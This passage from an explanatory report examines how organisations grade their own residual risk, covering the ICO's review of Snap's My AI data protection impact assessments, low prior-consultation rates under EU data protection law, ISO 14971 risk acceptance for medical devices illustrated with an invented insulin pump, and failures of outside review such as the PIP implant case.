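The ICO alleged that Snap had failed to consult and that its DPIAs fell short on every element Article 35 requires. They did not adequately explain how Snap used personal data for advertising or how long it kept the data. They also did not consider how generative AI might change what people disclosed, or assess the risks of targeting advertisements at teenagers and handling sensitive data on a large scale. The first two versions contained no safeguards specific to children. The first three relied on a warning against sharing sensitive information, which Snap later removed from the chatbot's opening notice without giving a reason. The ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had confirmed in writing that a new DPIA complied with the law,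 which would have amounted to external sign-off on the assessment.

Snap replied that "high" was a clerical mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that meetings on 22–24 February had concluded that the risk to children was medium, and that the team had recorded this wrongly and repeated the error in later versions without noticing. The ICO found some inconsistency in Snap's account, and observed that an error of this importance had survived four rounds of a process that Snap described as rigorous. It still accepted that Snap had concluded the risk was medium, which meant that Snap had never had a duty to consult.

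Whether Snap should have consulted the ICO therefore depended on what Snap had believed about the risk. The ICO did not publish its own estimate. If Snap had rated the risk "medium" in its first DPIA, the ICO would have had no obvious basis for alleging a failure to consult, although its complaints about the quality of the assessment would have stood.

On 22 November 2023 Snap submitted a fifth, much longer DPIA. It gave reasons for its ratings, described alternative safeguards that Snap had rejected, and went through the 15 principles of the ICO's code on children's data. The ICO's decision reports these ratings, among others:

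| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teenagers see unsuitable content or advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers don't understand how Snap uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Users share sensitive data that could leak or be misused | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |

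Read literally, Article 36(1) would have required Snap to consult the ICO over the risk in either of the first two rows. The ICO held that Snap had no such duty because no residual risk remained high. The table rates a "probable" and "significant" risk as "high" in two rows but "medium" in the third. In the third row, Snap may have meant that it would probably handle sensitive data, not that harm was probable. The ICO reported the ratings without commenting on the difference.

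On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth DPIA complied with Article 35 and that it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. It made no final finding that the earlier four had broken the law, and it declined to endorse Snap's conclusions. Snap had predicted, for instance, that people would if anything be more cautious with My AI than with older online search services. The ICO took this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, but didn't decide whether the prediction was right. It cited a 2019 High Court ruling that a controller must exercise "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". A controller can meet that standard and still underrate a risk. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law News cautioned that the outcome was not an unequivocal "all clear" for My AI, since the ICO had left other questions open, such as whether Snap kept data for too long.

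The investigation led Snap to rewrite the chatbot's opening notice in December 2023 and later to give parents a way to switch My AI off on a teenager's account. Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, said in the ICO (2024) statement closing the case that the investigation should be a "warning shot for industry". But the ICO never ordered Snap to suspend the chatbot, which had been on the market for almost nine months before Snap produced a DPIA that the ICO found compliant.

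## What do consultation rates show about self-graded privacy risk?

Controllers rarely tell a data protection authority that a project will still carry a high risk after safeguards, but the known figures don't show how often they should have. The most useful evidence comes from the supervisor of the EU's own institutions, which read 79 data protection impact assessments from controllers that had decided not to consult it. In nearly half, the controller had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights, so it had little basis for calling the remaining risk acceptable. These failures don't prove that the remaining risk was high, and nobody seems to have reassessed the projects to find out.

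### The EDPS survey of 2024

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions and agencies, including the European Commission and the European Parliament, handle personal data. These bodies follow their own regulation, whose rules on DPIAs and consultation are much like the GDPR's. They must consult the EDPS if a high risk remains "even after mitigation measures have been identified", as the EDPS put it in 2026.

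In 2024 the EDPS sent a questionnaire to 72 institutions and asked each for its last two DPIAs where the institution had decided not to consult the EDPS. It asked the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat for ten each, so it could have received 168 DPIAs, but it received 79. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports that 31 institutions had never done a DPIA or had none that fitted the request, which explains most of the gap. The institutions had completed 242 DPIAs since 2018. Only three institutions had done more than 20, and 41 had done one or none.

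| What the EDPS found | DPIAs, out of 79 |
| --- | --- |
| Inadequate assessment of the risks to people's rights | 37 |
| Less than the legal minimum on whether the processing was necessary and proportionate | 15 |
| A record of some input from the data protection officer | 45 |
| A record of the officer's advice on whether to consult the EDPS | 26 |
| A record of consulting representatives of the people affected | 3 |

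An institution with no record of asking its officer may still have done so, but no one can check. García Sánchez adds that some institutions either did not consider the officer's input or overruled it.

Several institutions said they had never consulted the EDPS because their safeguards had always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS had predicted few consultations in its guidance, but García Sánchez says it expected "definitely more than the ones received". According to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), institutions understood and used DPIAs better than in 2020, but their risk analysis still lacked depth and they described their safeguards poorly.

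### Counts from national authorities

National authorities too receive "very few requests" for prior consultation, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reported in 2024. FRA carried out 70 interviews with staff at the authorities of all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023.

The widest set of figures is older. GDPR.pl, a Polish privacy website, asked Europe's data protection authorities how many requests for prior consultation they had received. Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) published the replies that October in *The requests for prior consultation*, along with the number of fines in some of the countries.

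| Country | Requests for consultation | Fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| UK | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | Very few, none leading to advice | 9 |

Finland, with about a fifteenth of Germany's population, had 90 times as many requests. Finnish data processing can hardly be that much more dangerous, so most of the difference must come from national law, controllers' habits or how authorities count requests. Germany also divides supervision between federal and state authorities, and Osiej and Czarnecki don't make clear how many of them the German figure covers.

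The number of prior consultations in the UK has stayed low. In reply to a freedom of information request, the ICO (2023) said it had dealt with four in the 2022/23 financial year that involved a high risk the controller could not mitigate. The ten requests in the GDPR.pl figures also come to about four a year if the count starts in May 2018.

The person who wrote to the ICO used the literal wording of Article 36, but the ICO interpreted it as referring to residual risk, which may have made the count much smaller.

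Europol, the EU's police agency, consults far more often. In 2025 the EDPS issued eight opinions in response to Europol's requests, on subjects including machine-learning models that sort personal data, searches of border databases and a tool for analysing blockchain records. The survey leaves these out because the EDPS limited it to administrative data. A policy paper from the EDPS (2020) describes consultations under Europol's rules as "functionally very similar" to those of other institutions, while allowing for some differences. Europol handles more dangerous material than most agencies, so its record doesn't mean that the others should have consulted as often. But it weakens the argument that the procedure is too cumbersome for anyone to use regularly.

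### Why the counts are not rates

A consultation rate would be the number of consultations divided by the number of DPIAs. García Sánchez gives the number of DPIAs that EU institutions completed but not the number of consultations. National figures exist for consultations, but nobody knows how many DPIAs there are because controllers don't have to register them.

Even an accurate consultation rate would not show how well controllers grade their own risk unless someone also knew how many projects really left a high risk. Suppose controllers in one country complete 1,000 DPIAs in a year and consult the authority about four, a rate of 0.4%. If only those four projects left a high risk, the controllers graded every project correctly. The rate would be the same if 46 other projects also left a high risk and the controllers missed them all.

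The 79 DPIAs in the EDPS survey can't show the consultation rate either, because the EDPS asked only for cases in which the institution had chosen not to consult. That makes them the right documents to search for missed risks. But they are not a random sample, since each institution sent its most recent ones and a small agency could send as many as a much larger one.

Authorities also count different things. The GDPR.pl table lists requests, while the ICO's later figure covers only consultations with a high risk that the controller could not mitigate. The Polish authority did not count a few letters headed "request for prior consultation" whose senders only wanted its view on a specific case, but a less strict authority might have. Countries may also require consultation on certain public-interest projects whatever the controller thinks of its own safeguards, which would raise their totals.

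The number of DPIAs probably grew less than García Sánchez's comparison of 17 in 2020 with 242 in 2024 suggests. The EDPS received the 17 finished DPIAs in its first survey of them, when it asked each institution for no more than its latest two. The count was also low partly because, as the EDPS noted, projects it had already cleared under the previous law needed no new assessment until the end of 2020.

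### Safeguards that work and projects that stop

The institutions that never consulted may be right about their safeguards. Most have had few occasions to consult. If one DPIA in ten left a high risk, an institution that had completed two would have an 81% chance of having no reason to consult. A small agency's lack of consultations is therefore weak evidence either way. Across all 242 DPIAs, the same proportion would produce about 24 cases, so a very low total number of consultations would be more informative.

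If safeguards explained the low consultation numbers, the DPIAs should show which safeguard reduces which risk and by how much, but many did not. García Sánchez describes one that mentioned "possible measures" without identifying any, and two that covered the treatment of risks in less than a page. He also reminded institutions to match their safeguards to the risks they had found, and not to copy documents from their service providers. An institution may have good safeguards and describe them badly, but a reader can't tell this from the DPIA.

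Controllers may also drop or redesign projects that look too risky. That would be a success for self-assessment and would lower the number of consultations without anyone underrating a risk. Projects do stop at this stage. In 2025 Europol withdrew one consultation request before the EDPS had given its opinion. It paused another, about a tool to find faces in images and blur those of children, because of unresolved legal questions about the data used to refine the tool. But Europol had already gone to the authority in both cases. No comparable figures exist for projects that controllers abandoned on their own, and a survey of DPIAs for projects that went ahead would miss those projects.

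### Informal advice, fines and forms

Some controllers get advice without using the formal procedure. García Sánchez reports that certain institutions consulted the EDPS informally, and the misdirected Polish letters show a similar demand for advice. Snap also asked the ICO for a meeting before My AI's full launch. Informal advice therefore explains part of the shortfall, though no one has measured how much. It is also a weaker check, because a controller asking informally can choose what to show the authority, whereas a formal request must include the DPIA. Two institutions instead said they had not consulted because they had relied on other institutions' DPIAs.

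Osiej and Czarnecki suspect that fear plays a part. In their experience, Polish managers avoid contact with an authority that seems ready to impose fines. They saw some sign that countries with fewer fines had more consultations, but said they had too little data to establish a cause.

The figures support the idea even less than Osiej and Czarnecki suggest. The pattern depends entirely on Germany and Poland. In the other four countries with figures for both, more fines go with more requests: Finland has the most of each, followed by the UK, then Latvia and Iceland. The comparison also doesn't adjust for population. Finland had imposed about three times as many fines per person as Germany. And as Osiej and Czarnecki recognise, consultation could itself reduce fines, if controllers that consult first are less likely to break the law. The managers may well be reluctant to consult, but the best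 evidence of this is what they told their lawyers.

The paperwork probably deters some controllers from consulting. Poland's authority, which calls its procedure "highly formalised", gave no advice on the first request it received, in October 2018, because the power of attorney was wrong and the controller had left out required information. The process may be easier elsewhere, which could explain some of the variation in consultation rates between countries.

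Fear and paperwork both give a controller more reason to record a grade that lets it avoid the authority, so they aren't really alternative explanations to underrating.

### Risks that controllers leave out

The staff FRA interviewed were less cynical, and took the low numbers of DPIAs and consultations as a sign that controllers did not fully understand the risks or know how to identify and prevent them. They found this especially striking in AI development. These were impressions from people who mostly see the cases that reach them, but the EDPS surveys contain examples of the same problem.

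In 2020 several institutions with buildings near the routes of political demonstrations sent in their DPIAs for security cameras. Some listed demonstrators as a possible security threat, but almost none mentioned that the cameras might discourage people from demonstrating, even though the EDPS's guidance gave this example. One data protection officer told the EDPS that colleagues justified projects by the agency's business needs without considering the point of view of the people whose data it used.

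García Sánchez found a related weakness four years later. Institutions relied too much on information security methods, which deal with leaks, break-ins and failures. Those methods can miss the harm a system causes when it works as planned, such as when a camera films a protest. Institutions often gave numerical scores without explaining them, and some identified a risk and then ignored it in the assessment.

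Careless scoring could make a project look safer or riskier than it is, but leaving a risk out can only make it look safer. If the 37 inadequate DPIAs mostly suffered from omissions, their errors would tend to favour going ahead. The EDPS did not report how many of the 37 verdicts would have changed with a fuller assessment.

Controllers also grade themselves at an earlier stage, when they decide whether a project needs a DPIA. If they decide it doesn't, they don't go on to assess its residual risk. EU institutions go through a list of warning signs and normally do a DPIA if at least two apply. During the pandemic, one institution screened a project to track its staff's health, including symptoms in their households. It ticked only the box for sensitive data and did no DPIA. The EDPS pointed out that children in those households could count as vulnerable people, and that staff with symptoms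 might automatically be barred from the building. Either point would have brought the total to two.

By 2024 García Sánchez saw no structural problem in how institutions recognised risks during screening, but he found that some left a risk they had identified out of the DPIA, often because the template had no place for it. They then based their decision not to consult on that incomplete DPIA.

### Who takes part in a DPIA

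Outsiders could catch some of these omissions, but few take part in DPIAs. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who work on DPIAs in companies, public services and research bodies. The survey ran in March 2025 and received 29 usable responses. More than four-fifths of respondents said their teams included a data protection officer, an IT expert and a specialist in the project. Only five (17%) said that representatives of the people affected took part, and 14% mentioned outside DPIA experts. Almost half worked in teams of two to four.

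Few outsiders can read a completed data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Two of the 29 respondents said their organisation published its DPIAs, and 12 said it shared them with outside parties on request. Among the EU institutions, only eight told the European Data Protection Supervisor that they had a policy of publishing theirs.

Seventeen respondents rated their own DPIAs good or very good, 11 called them acceptable and one called them poor. Yet 17 respondents named lack of time among their three biggest difficulties, and 23 named the complexity of the processing. One would expect ratings like these both from people who grade well and from people who don't notice what they have missed.

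Hansen and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and social media, and they acknowledge that these respondents are probably more involved in data protection than average. With 29 answers, each one changes a result by more than three percentage points. The survey is better evidence that outsiders seldom take part than of the exact percentages, and the EDPS's figure of three out of 79 also suggests that outsiders seldom take part.

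### Regrading a random sample

To find out whether controllers underrate residual risk, an independent reviewer would have to regrade a random sample of the DPIAs that controllers never sent to the authority. An authority could list controllers, require each to declare its DPIAs, and pick from them at random. The sample should also include some projects that controllers screened out and some that they abandoned.

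The present evidence is compatible with almost any share of DPIAs having high residual risk. Regrading 100 DPIAs would narrow that range considerably. If assessors found no high residual risk in the sample, the true share would very probably be below about 4%. If they found ten DPIAs with high residual risk, it would probably be between 5% and 18%.

The assessors would need a way to separate bias from ordinary disagreement. Cox showed that two careful people can rate the same risk differently. Since every DPIA in this sample would have a grade below "high", a second opinion would raise some of them even if controllers were fair. Two outsiders should grade each DPIA separately, without seeing the controller's score. If their grades differed from each other as much as from the controller's, the grades would be noisy. If both outsiders usually graded higher than the controller, that would be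 evidence of underrating. The outsiders should also regrade some DPIAs that controllers did submit for consultation, to see how many they would lower.

An authority would probably have to organise the work itself. The ICO refused to release even the titles of the four DPIAs it received in 2022/23, because it is a criminal offence for its staff to disclose such information without lawful authority. It could still publish totals. Money and staff are a bigger obstacle, since some officials FRA interviewed said their authorities lacked the resources to start investigations on their own initiative. The EDPS could begin more cheaply with the 79 DPIAs it already holds, though these would show only how recent assessments at EU institutions turned out.

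The EDPB's draft template would make regrading easier. As Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* explains, controllers would have to link each risk to specific safeguards and separate the risks of processing as designed from those of accidents and other abnormal events. An assessor could then see where a controller lowered a score and which safeguard it relied on.

Assessors working only from the documents would still miss any risk that the controller left out and that they could not infer from its project description. For at least part of the sample, they would have to examine the system itself and talk to the people who run it. That takes far longer than reading a form, and the EDPS carried out only five new on-the-spot audits in 2025.

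## Who accepts residual risk under medical device rules?

The manufacturer of a medical device sets its own limit on residual risk, estimates how much risk remains after its safeguards, and is the first to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Unlike a controller under data protection law, it usually can't put a risky product into use on that decision alone. In the EU, all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation designated by an EU state to assess devices and paid by the manufacturer. In the United States, the riskiest devices need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and most moderate-risk devices need FDA clearance.

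### One hazard of an insulin pump

An insulin pump is a small wearable device that delivers insulin under the skin of a person with diabetes day and night. Suppose a company is designing one, and a fault in the motor control could deliver several hours' worth of insulin at once while the user is asleep. The overdose could lower blood sugar enough to cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death. The company and its figures are invented, but the steps it follows come from ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, and from EU and US law.

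| Decision | In the pump example | Who makes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy and criterion | At most 1 severe low per 100,000 users a year from any one fault | The company's top management and project team |
| Estimate | 1 in 10,000 with no safeguard | The company |
| Risk control | A sensor that stops the motor | The company |
| Benefit-risk analysis, if the risk misses the criterion | Severe lows caused against severe lows prevented | The company |
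| Overall residual risk and sign-off | All the pump's risks against all its benefits | A person with authority in the company |
| Permission to sell | Certificate, approval or clearance | A notified body in the EU, the FDA in the US |
| Use by one patient | Pump or injections | The patient and doctor |
| Review after sale | Whether the estimate still holds | The company first, but authorities can intervene |

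### From the policy to the first estimate

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer's top management must define a policy for setting risk acceptance criteria, as van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. He led the working group responsible for the standard and works for the device manufacturer Philips. The policy must consider regulations in the countries where the company plans to sell, relevant international standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. Since the standard sets no acceptable level of risk, two companies could both follow it while one chooses a limit of 1 in 100,000 and the other 1 in 10,000.

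The project team then writes the criteria for this pump into a risk management plan. Van Vroonhoven says fixing them there helps keep the later evaluation objective, though nobody outside the company has to agree that the limit is strict enough. Many companies use a risk matrix here, but he warns that a matrix by itself is not a set of criteria, because the criteria must also reflect applicable laws and standards.

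To estimate a risk, the company first describes what the pump is for, who will use it and how they might predictably misuse it. It then traces the events that could lead from a hazard to harm. The standard's guidance document, ISO/TR 24971, has a long list of questions to help with this. *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from BSI, warns against using the list as a checklist, since a manufacturer could then miss any danger it leaves out. BSI is the British standards body and also has a notified body.

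The probability of harm can be written as P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The pump company puts P1, the chance of a large over-delivery, at 1 in 1,000 users a year. It puts P2 at 1 in 10, because most users would wake up or have enough sugar in their blood to avoid a severe low. P is therefore 1 in 10,000 users a year, ten times the company's limit.

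The company must estimate milder harms separately, because they may be common enough to add up to a larger risk than the worst case. Van Vroonhoven also wants companies to treat different sequences of events as separate risks. That makes the analysis more thorough, but it can make risks easier to accept when the limit applies to each one separately. If the company lists over-delivery as five risks with five causes, each has about a fifth of the probability and is more likely to fall within the limit.

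Van Vroonhoven discourages companies from estimating what the risk would be without a safeguard that is always part of the design. If the pump's sensor had been in the first design, the company would record only the lower risk with the sensor in place. As with the EDPB template, a reader of the file then couldn't easily see how much depends on the sensor working.

### Reducing the risk, or outweighing it

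The company must try safeguards in the order described earlier, first design, then protective measures, then warnings. It can't build a motor that never over-delivers, so it adds an independent sensor that cuts the power and sounds an alarm when the plunger moves too far. It also tells users in the instructions to disconnect the pump before they refill it.

The company then has to verify that the sensor is in place and works. If the sensor stops 95% of over-deliveries, the risk of a severe low falls to 1 in 200,000 and passes. If it stops only 80%, the risk is 1 in 50,000 and fails. As with the patient database, the result depends on the company's estimate of how well its own safeguard works. This estimate has a firmer basis than a choice between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale because engineers can cause faults on purpose and count how many the sensor catches, though the company still chooses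 which faults to try.

The manufacturer must also check whether the sensor creates new risks. If the sensor stops the pump for no reason, the user gets no insulin and can within hours develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

Suppose the sensor stops 80% and the company concludes that further risk control isn't practicable. Under the standard, it may then weigh the remaining risk against the benefit of using the pump. The fault causes 2 severe lows per 100,000 users a year (1 in 50,000), which is twice the company's own limit. The company can accept that risk if studies show that pump users have 500 fewer severe lows per 100,000 than people who inject insulin. If the benefits did not outweigh the risk, it would have to change the pump, restrict who may use it, or abandon it.

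The comparison is sensible, since refusing the pump would leave patients worse off. But a large benefit can outweigh almost any single fault. Twenty faults that each caused 30 severe lows per 100,000 users would all pass when compared individually with the 500 prevented, although together they would cause 600. The choice of alternative also matters, as Fischhoff and colleagues argued about acceptable risk in general. The pump compares very well with injections, but perhaps rather poorly with a rival pump that has a better sensor. BSI says that a device with more risk than the available alternatives, and no matching increase in benefit, may fall short of the state of the art.

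### The overall risk and the sign-off

The standard handles the problem of twenty faults in a separate step, where the manufacturer weighs all the remaining risks together against the device's benefits. Before 2019, this step had two stages. The manufacturer first compared the overall risk with its criteria, and considered the benefits only if the risk did not meet them. According to van Vroonhoven, it was unclear which criteria applied at the first stage, or whether benefits already counted there. The 2019 edition has a single evaluation, and the manufacturer must state its method and criteria in the plan. These criteria can differ from those for individual risks.

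The overall evaluation can also reveal that controls for different risks share a weakness. If the pump relies on one sensor to catch both over-delivery and a blocked tube, each risk may look well controlled, but a broken sensor would leave the user exposed to both. Van Vroonhoven suggests that a team of experts from different fields judge the overall risk, using data from similar devices. The standard does not require any of these experts to come from outside the company.

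Before the pump goes on sale, the company reviews whether it carried out its plan, and a person with the appropriate authority signs the resulting report. The 2019 edition requires the company to state in the plan who is responsible for that review. The company must also tell users about significant residual risks, so that they and their doctors can choose a different device. But BSI found that some parts of EU law seem to require companies to disclose every residual risk, and other parts only some. It said in 2019 that it would accept either approach until officials clarified the matter, but a manufacturer that disclosed only some risks had to record its reasons.

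### What happens after sale

The standard requires manufacturers to look for information about their devices in use, not just wait for complaints. Suppose 40,000 people use the pump for a year. If the sensor stops 95% of over-deliveries, the company should expect about two to get past it. If users report 12, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Twelve in 40,000 implies a severe low for about 1 user in 33,000, which is three times the limit. The true figure could be higher because users don't report every fault.

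The company would have to reopen its assessment, consider more safeguards and decide whether to act on the pumps it has already sold. Device makers therefore face a test similar to the one researchers applied to banks, though again only for faults that are common enough to count.

A pump can also become unacceptable even if the pump and its failure rate stay the same. Manufacturers must update their criteria when the state of the art changes, so a sensor that was good practice at launch may no longer be acceptable once competitors have a better one.

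### "As far as possible"

EU law limits the manufacturer's freedom to choose its criterion. Annex I of Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, requires that any risks be "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient" and compatible with a high level of protection. It also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer therefore can't stop reducing risk once it meets its own limit if another safeguard would make the pump safer without reducing its benefits.

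Following ISO 14971 is one voluntary way to show compliance with parts of Annex I. Under a 2021 European amendment to the standard, this works only if the manufacturer's policy produces criteria that comply with the regulation. The amendment also lists seven phrasings that the regulation uses for the duty to reduce risk, including "reduced as far as possible" and "minimized".

Some safety regimes instead require a company to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. In British workplace safety law, for example, an employer can refuse a further precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose the pump company could replace the sensor that stops 80% of over-deliveries with one that stops 95%, for an extra €40 per pump. If a pump lasts four years, that is €10 per user per year, or €1 million a year for 100,000 users. The better sensor would prevent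 1.5 severe lows a year, at about €670,000 each. The company could argue under the practicability rule that this is too much, but under Annex I it should fit the better sensor unless that sensor causes harm of its own, for example by stopping the pump too often.

In practice the two policies are closer than their wording suggests. Van Vroonhoven takes "practicable" to mean technically feasible in practice, which excludes cost. BSI says that manufacturers should not use economic practicability to justify unnecessary risk. But it accepts that a device's cost may influence the available data on the state of the art, and that the state of the art need not be the most advanced technology. If the better sensor is so expensive that few manufacturers use it, a manufacturer can argue that good practice doesn't yet include it.

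Taken literally, "as far as possible" sets no end point, so someone must decide where to stop. BSI says to keep adding controls until they no longer reduce the risk or they start to worsen the benefit-risk ratio. Van Vroonhoven would let manufacturers take the end point from international standards that prescribe technical solutions, or from specific legal limits. Where neither exists, he uses a risk matrix that combines probability and severity, which again relies on the manufacturer's own scale.

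### Who checks in the EU

EU law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. For most class I devices, such as ordinary wheelchairs, the manufacturer declares that the device complies and puts it on sale. A notified body checks a class I device only if it is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument, and then checks only those aspects.

Devices in every higher class need review by a notified body, which audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical files, a sample of them for most class IIa and IIb devices and all of them for class III. According to BSI, it must also verify that the manufacturer's risk management and its weighing of benefit against risk are adequate. If it isn't satisfied, it can refuse the certificate the manufacturer needs to sell the device lawfully in the EU. This is a form of external sign-off,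 although the notified body is a private firm and the manufacturer is its customer.

An insulin pump normally falls in class IIb because it delivers a drug in a potentially hazardous way. A pump that measures blood sugar and adjusts the dose automatically falls in class III. For a new type of class IIb pump, the notified body must also send its assessment of the clinical evidence to an EU expert panel. The panel may give an opinion, and the notified body can depart from that opinion if it explains why. Both are external to the manufacturer, and the notified body signs off.

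The notified body judges whether the company's reasoning satisfies the law. It has no official number to compare with the company's 1 in 100,000. If the company had chosen 1 in 10,000, the notified body could object that rival pumps do better or that a further safeguard was possible, but it would have to support that objection with evidence about other devices.

Manufacturers also propose the class of their own devices. A notified body can dispute the choice, and the national authority then decides. But if a manufacturer wrongly puts a device in class I, a notified body may never review it. National authorities can still investigate a device on the market and order its withdrawal.

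### Approval and clearance in the United States

The FDA decides whether the riskiest devices may be sold, through premarket approval. The manufacturer must provide valid scientific evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. The manufacturer's internal limit on acceptable risk doesn't bind the FDA, but the agency depends on the manufacturer for most of the evidence.

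Most moderate-risk devices that need FDA review go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one.

Suppose an existing pump causes 3 severe lows per 100,000 users a year through over-delivery. The new pump causes 2, which is fewer than the existing pump but above its own company's limit of 1. The FDA could find the two pumps equivalent without deciding whether 2 is acceptable. It would be relying largely on an earlier decision about the older pump, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with another. The oldest devices in such chains were on sale before the 1976 law that introduced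 these reviews.

The FDA can still scrutinize a device closely before clearing it. In 2014 guidance, it asked manufacturers of infusion pumps, including insulin pumps, to submit a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer can use it to follow the company's reasoning from each hazard to its safeguard and the tests of that safeguard.

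The same kind of product can move between routes. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first pump to adjust background insulin automatically, went through premarket approval in 2016. In 2019 the FDA created a moderate-risk category for pumps that can work with other companies' dosing software, and later pumps of that type can use 510(k). The category's special requirements settled some questions about acceptable performance for the whole group at once.

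The FDA's new quality system regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, incorporates the international quality standard ISO 13485 into US law. The previous regulation mentioned risk analysis only briefly, as part of design validation. ISO 13485 requires a risk-based approach across the quality system and documented risk management while a company develops and makes a product. BSI treats ISO 14971 as the state of the art for meeting that requirement, though the US rule doesn't make it compulsory. FDA inspectors can now read internal audits and management reviews that the old rules generally let companies withhold. This gives them a better view of how a company decided that residual risk was acceptable, but the rule doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

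### The EU revision in 2026

The European Commission proposed revising the device rules on 16 December 2025, after shortages and the withdrawal of some critical devices. The Council of the European Union's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, says the proposal would keep notified bodies but make their involvement "more proportionate to the risk of devices", with more flexible audits. It would also lighten the requirements for devices that use well-established technology. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* adds that the proposal would relax the classification of certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates.

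These changes leave the first acceptance decision with the manufacturer and would mostly reduce how often or how closely outsiders review it. Other parts of the proposal could strengthen checks by having teams of experts from several countries help monitor notified bodies and by giving expert panels a broader role. Governments broadly supported the package, but several worried about the combined effect of the simplifications. Several also feared that lower fees for small manufacturers could leave some notified bodies short of money, a predictable problem when companies pay for their own assessments.

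The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the EU's AI law could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so it has both expertise and a stake in the outcome. As of June, the full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, and governments had not yet agreed on a common position.

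## Does outside review correct the maker's judgement?

Outside review can correct a maker's judgement, but it often fails when the maker chooses and pays the reviewer. In an experiment in India, changing who chose, paid and rechecked environmental auditors removed about four-fifths of their false passes. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on medical devices, where the evidence comes from a scandal, an undercover investigation and comparisons between Europe and the United States. None of these isolates the effect of the reviewer's fee.

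### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with what Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) calls low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. French authorities discovered this in 2010. By then more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

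PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body to audit the factory's quality system (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using approved silicone. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device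 might break the rules, it had to take every step necessary to find out.

The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Those courts disagreed. German courts rejected Schmitt's claim, with the final ruling in June 2017. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it (National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes the contrast with Germany). An appeal court reversed that judgment in July 2015 and dismissed the claims of more than 3,000 people (Yeo, 2015, *TÜV Rheinland’s legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*). France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal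 held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The PIP case is weaker evidence that payment by the manufacturer compromises a reviewer than people often assume. TÜV Rheinland had a commercial reason not to annoy PIP, its customer, but PIP was also committing fraud, and a government inspector who scheduled visits in advance and read only the quality files might have missed it too. The case does show that a reviewer can follow the rules, as a court later reads them, without ever looking at the product.

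### An invented hip implant

In 2012 the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested whether notified bodies would approve a device they should reject. Experts wrote a file for a fictitious hip replacement, based on a banned product that had reportedly harmed thousands of patients. Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave it provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one said that they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and the fee depended on whether the device passed.

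In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) describes how reporters posing as staff of a Chinese device company met in Seoul with ITC in Asia, a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. The firm said it had over 1,000 clients, and one employee told the reporters, "We only focus on how to help our clients."

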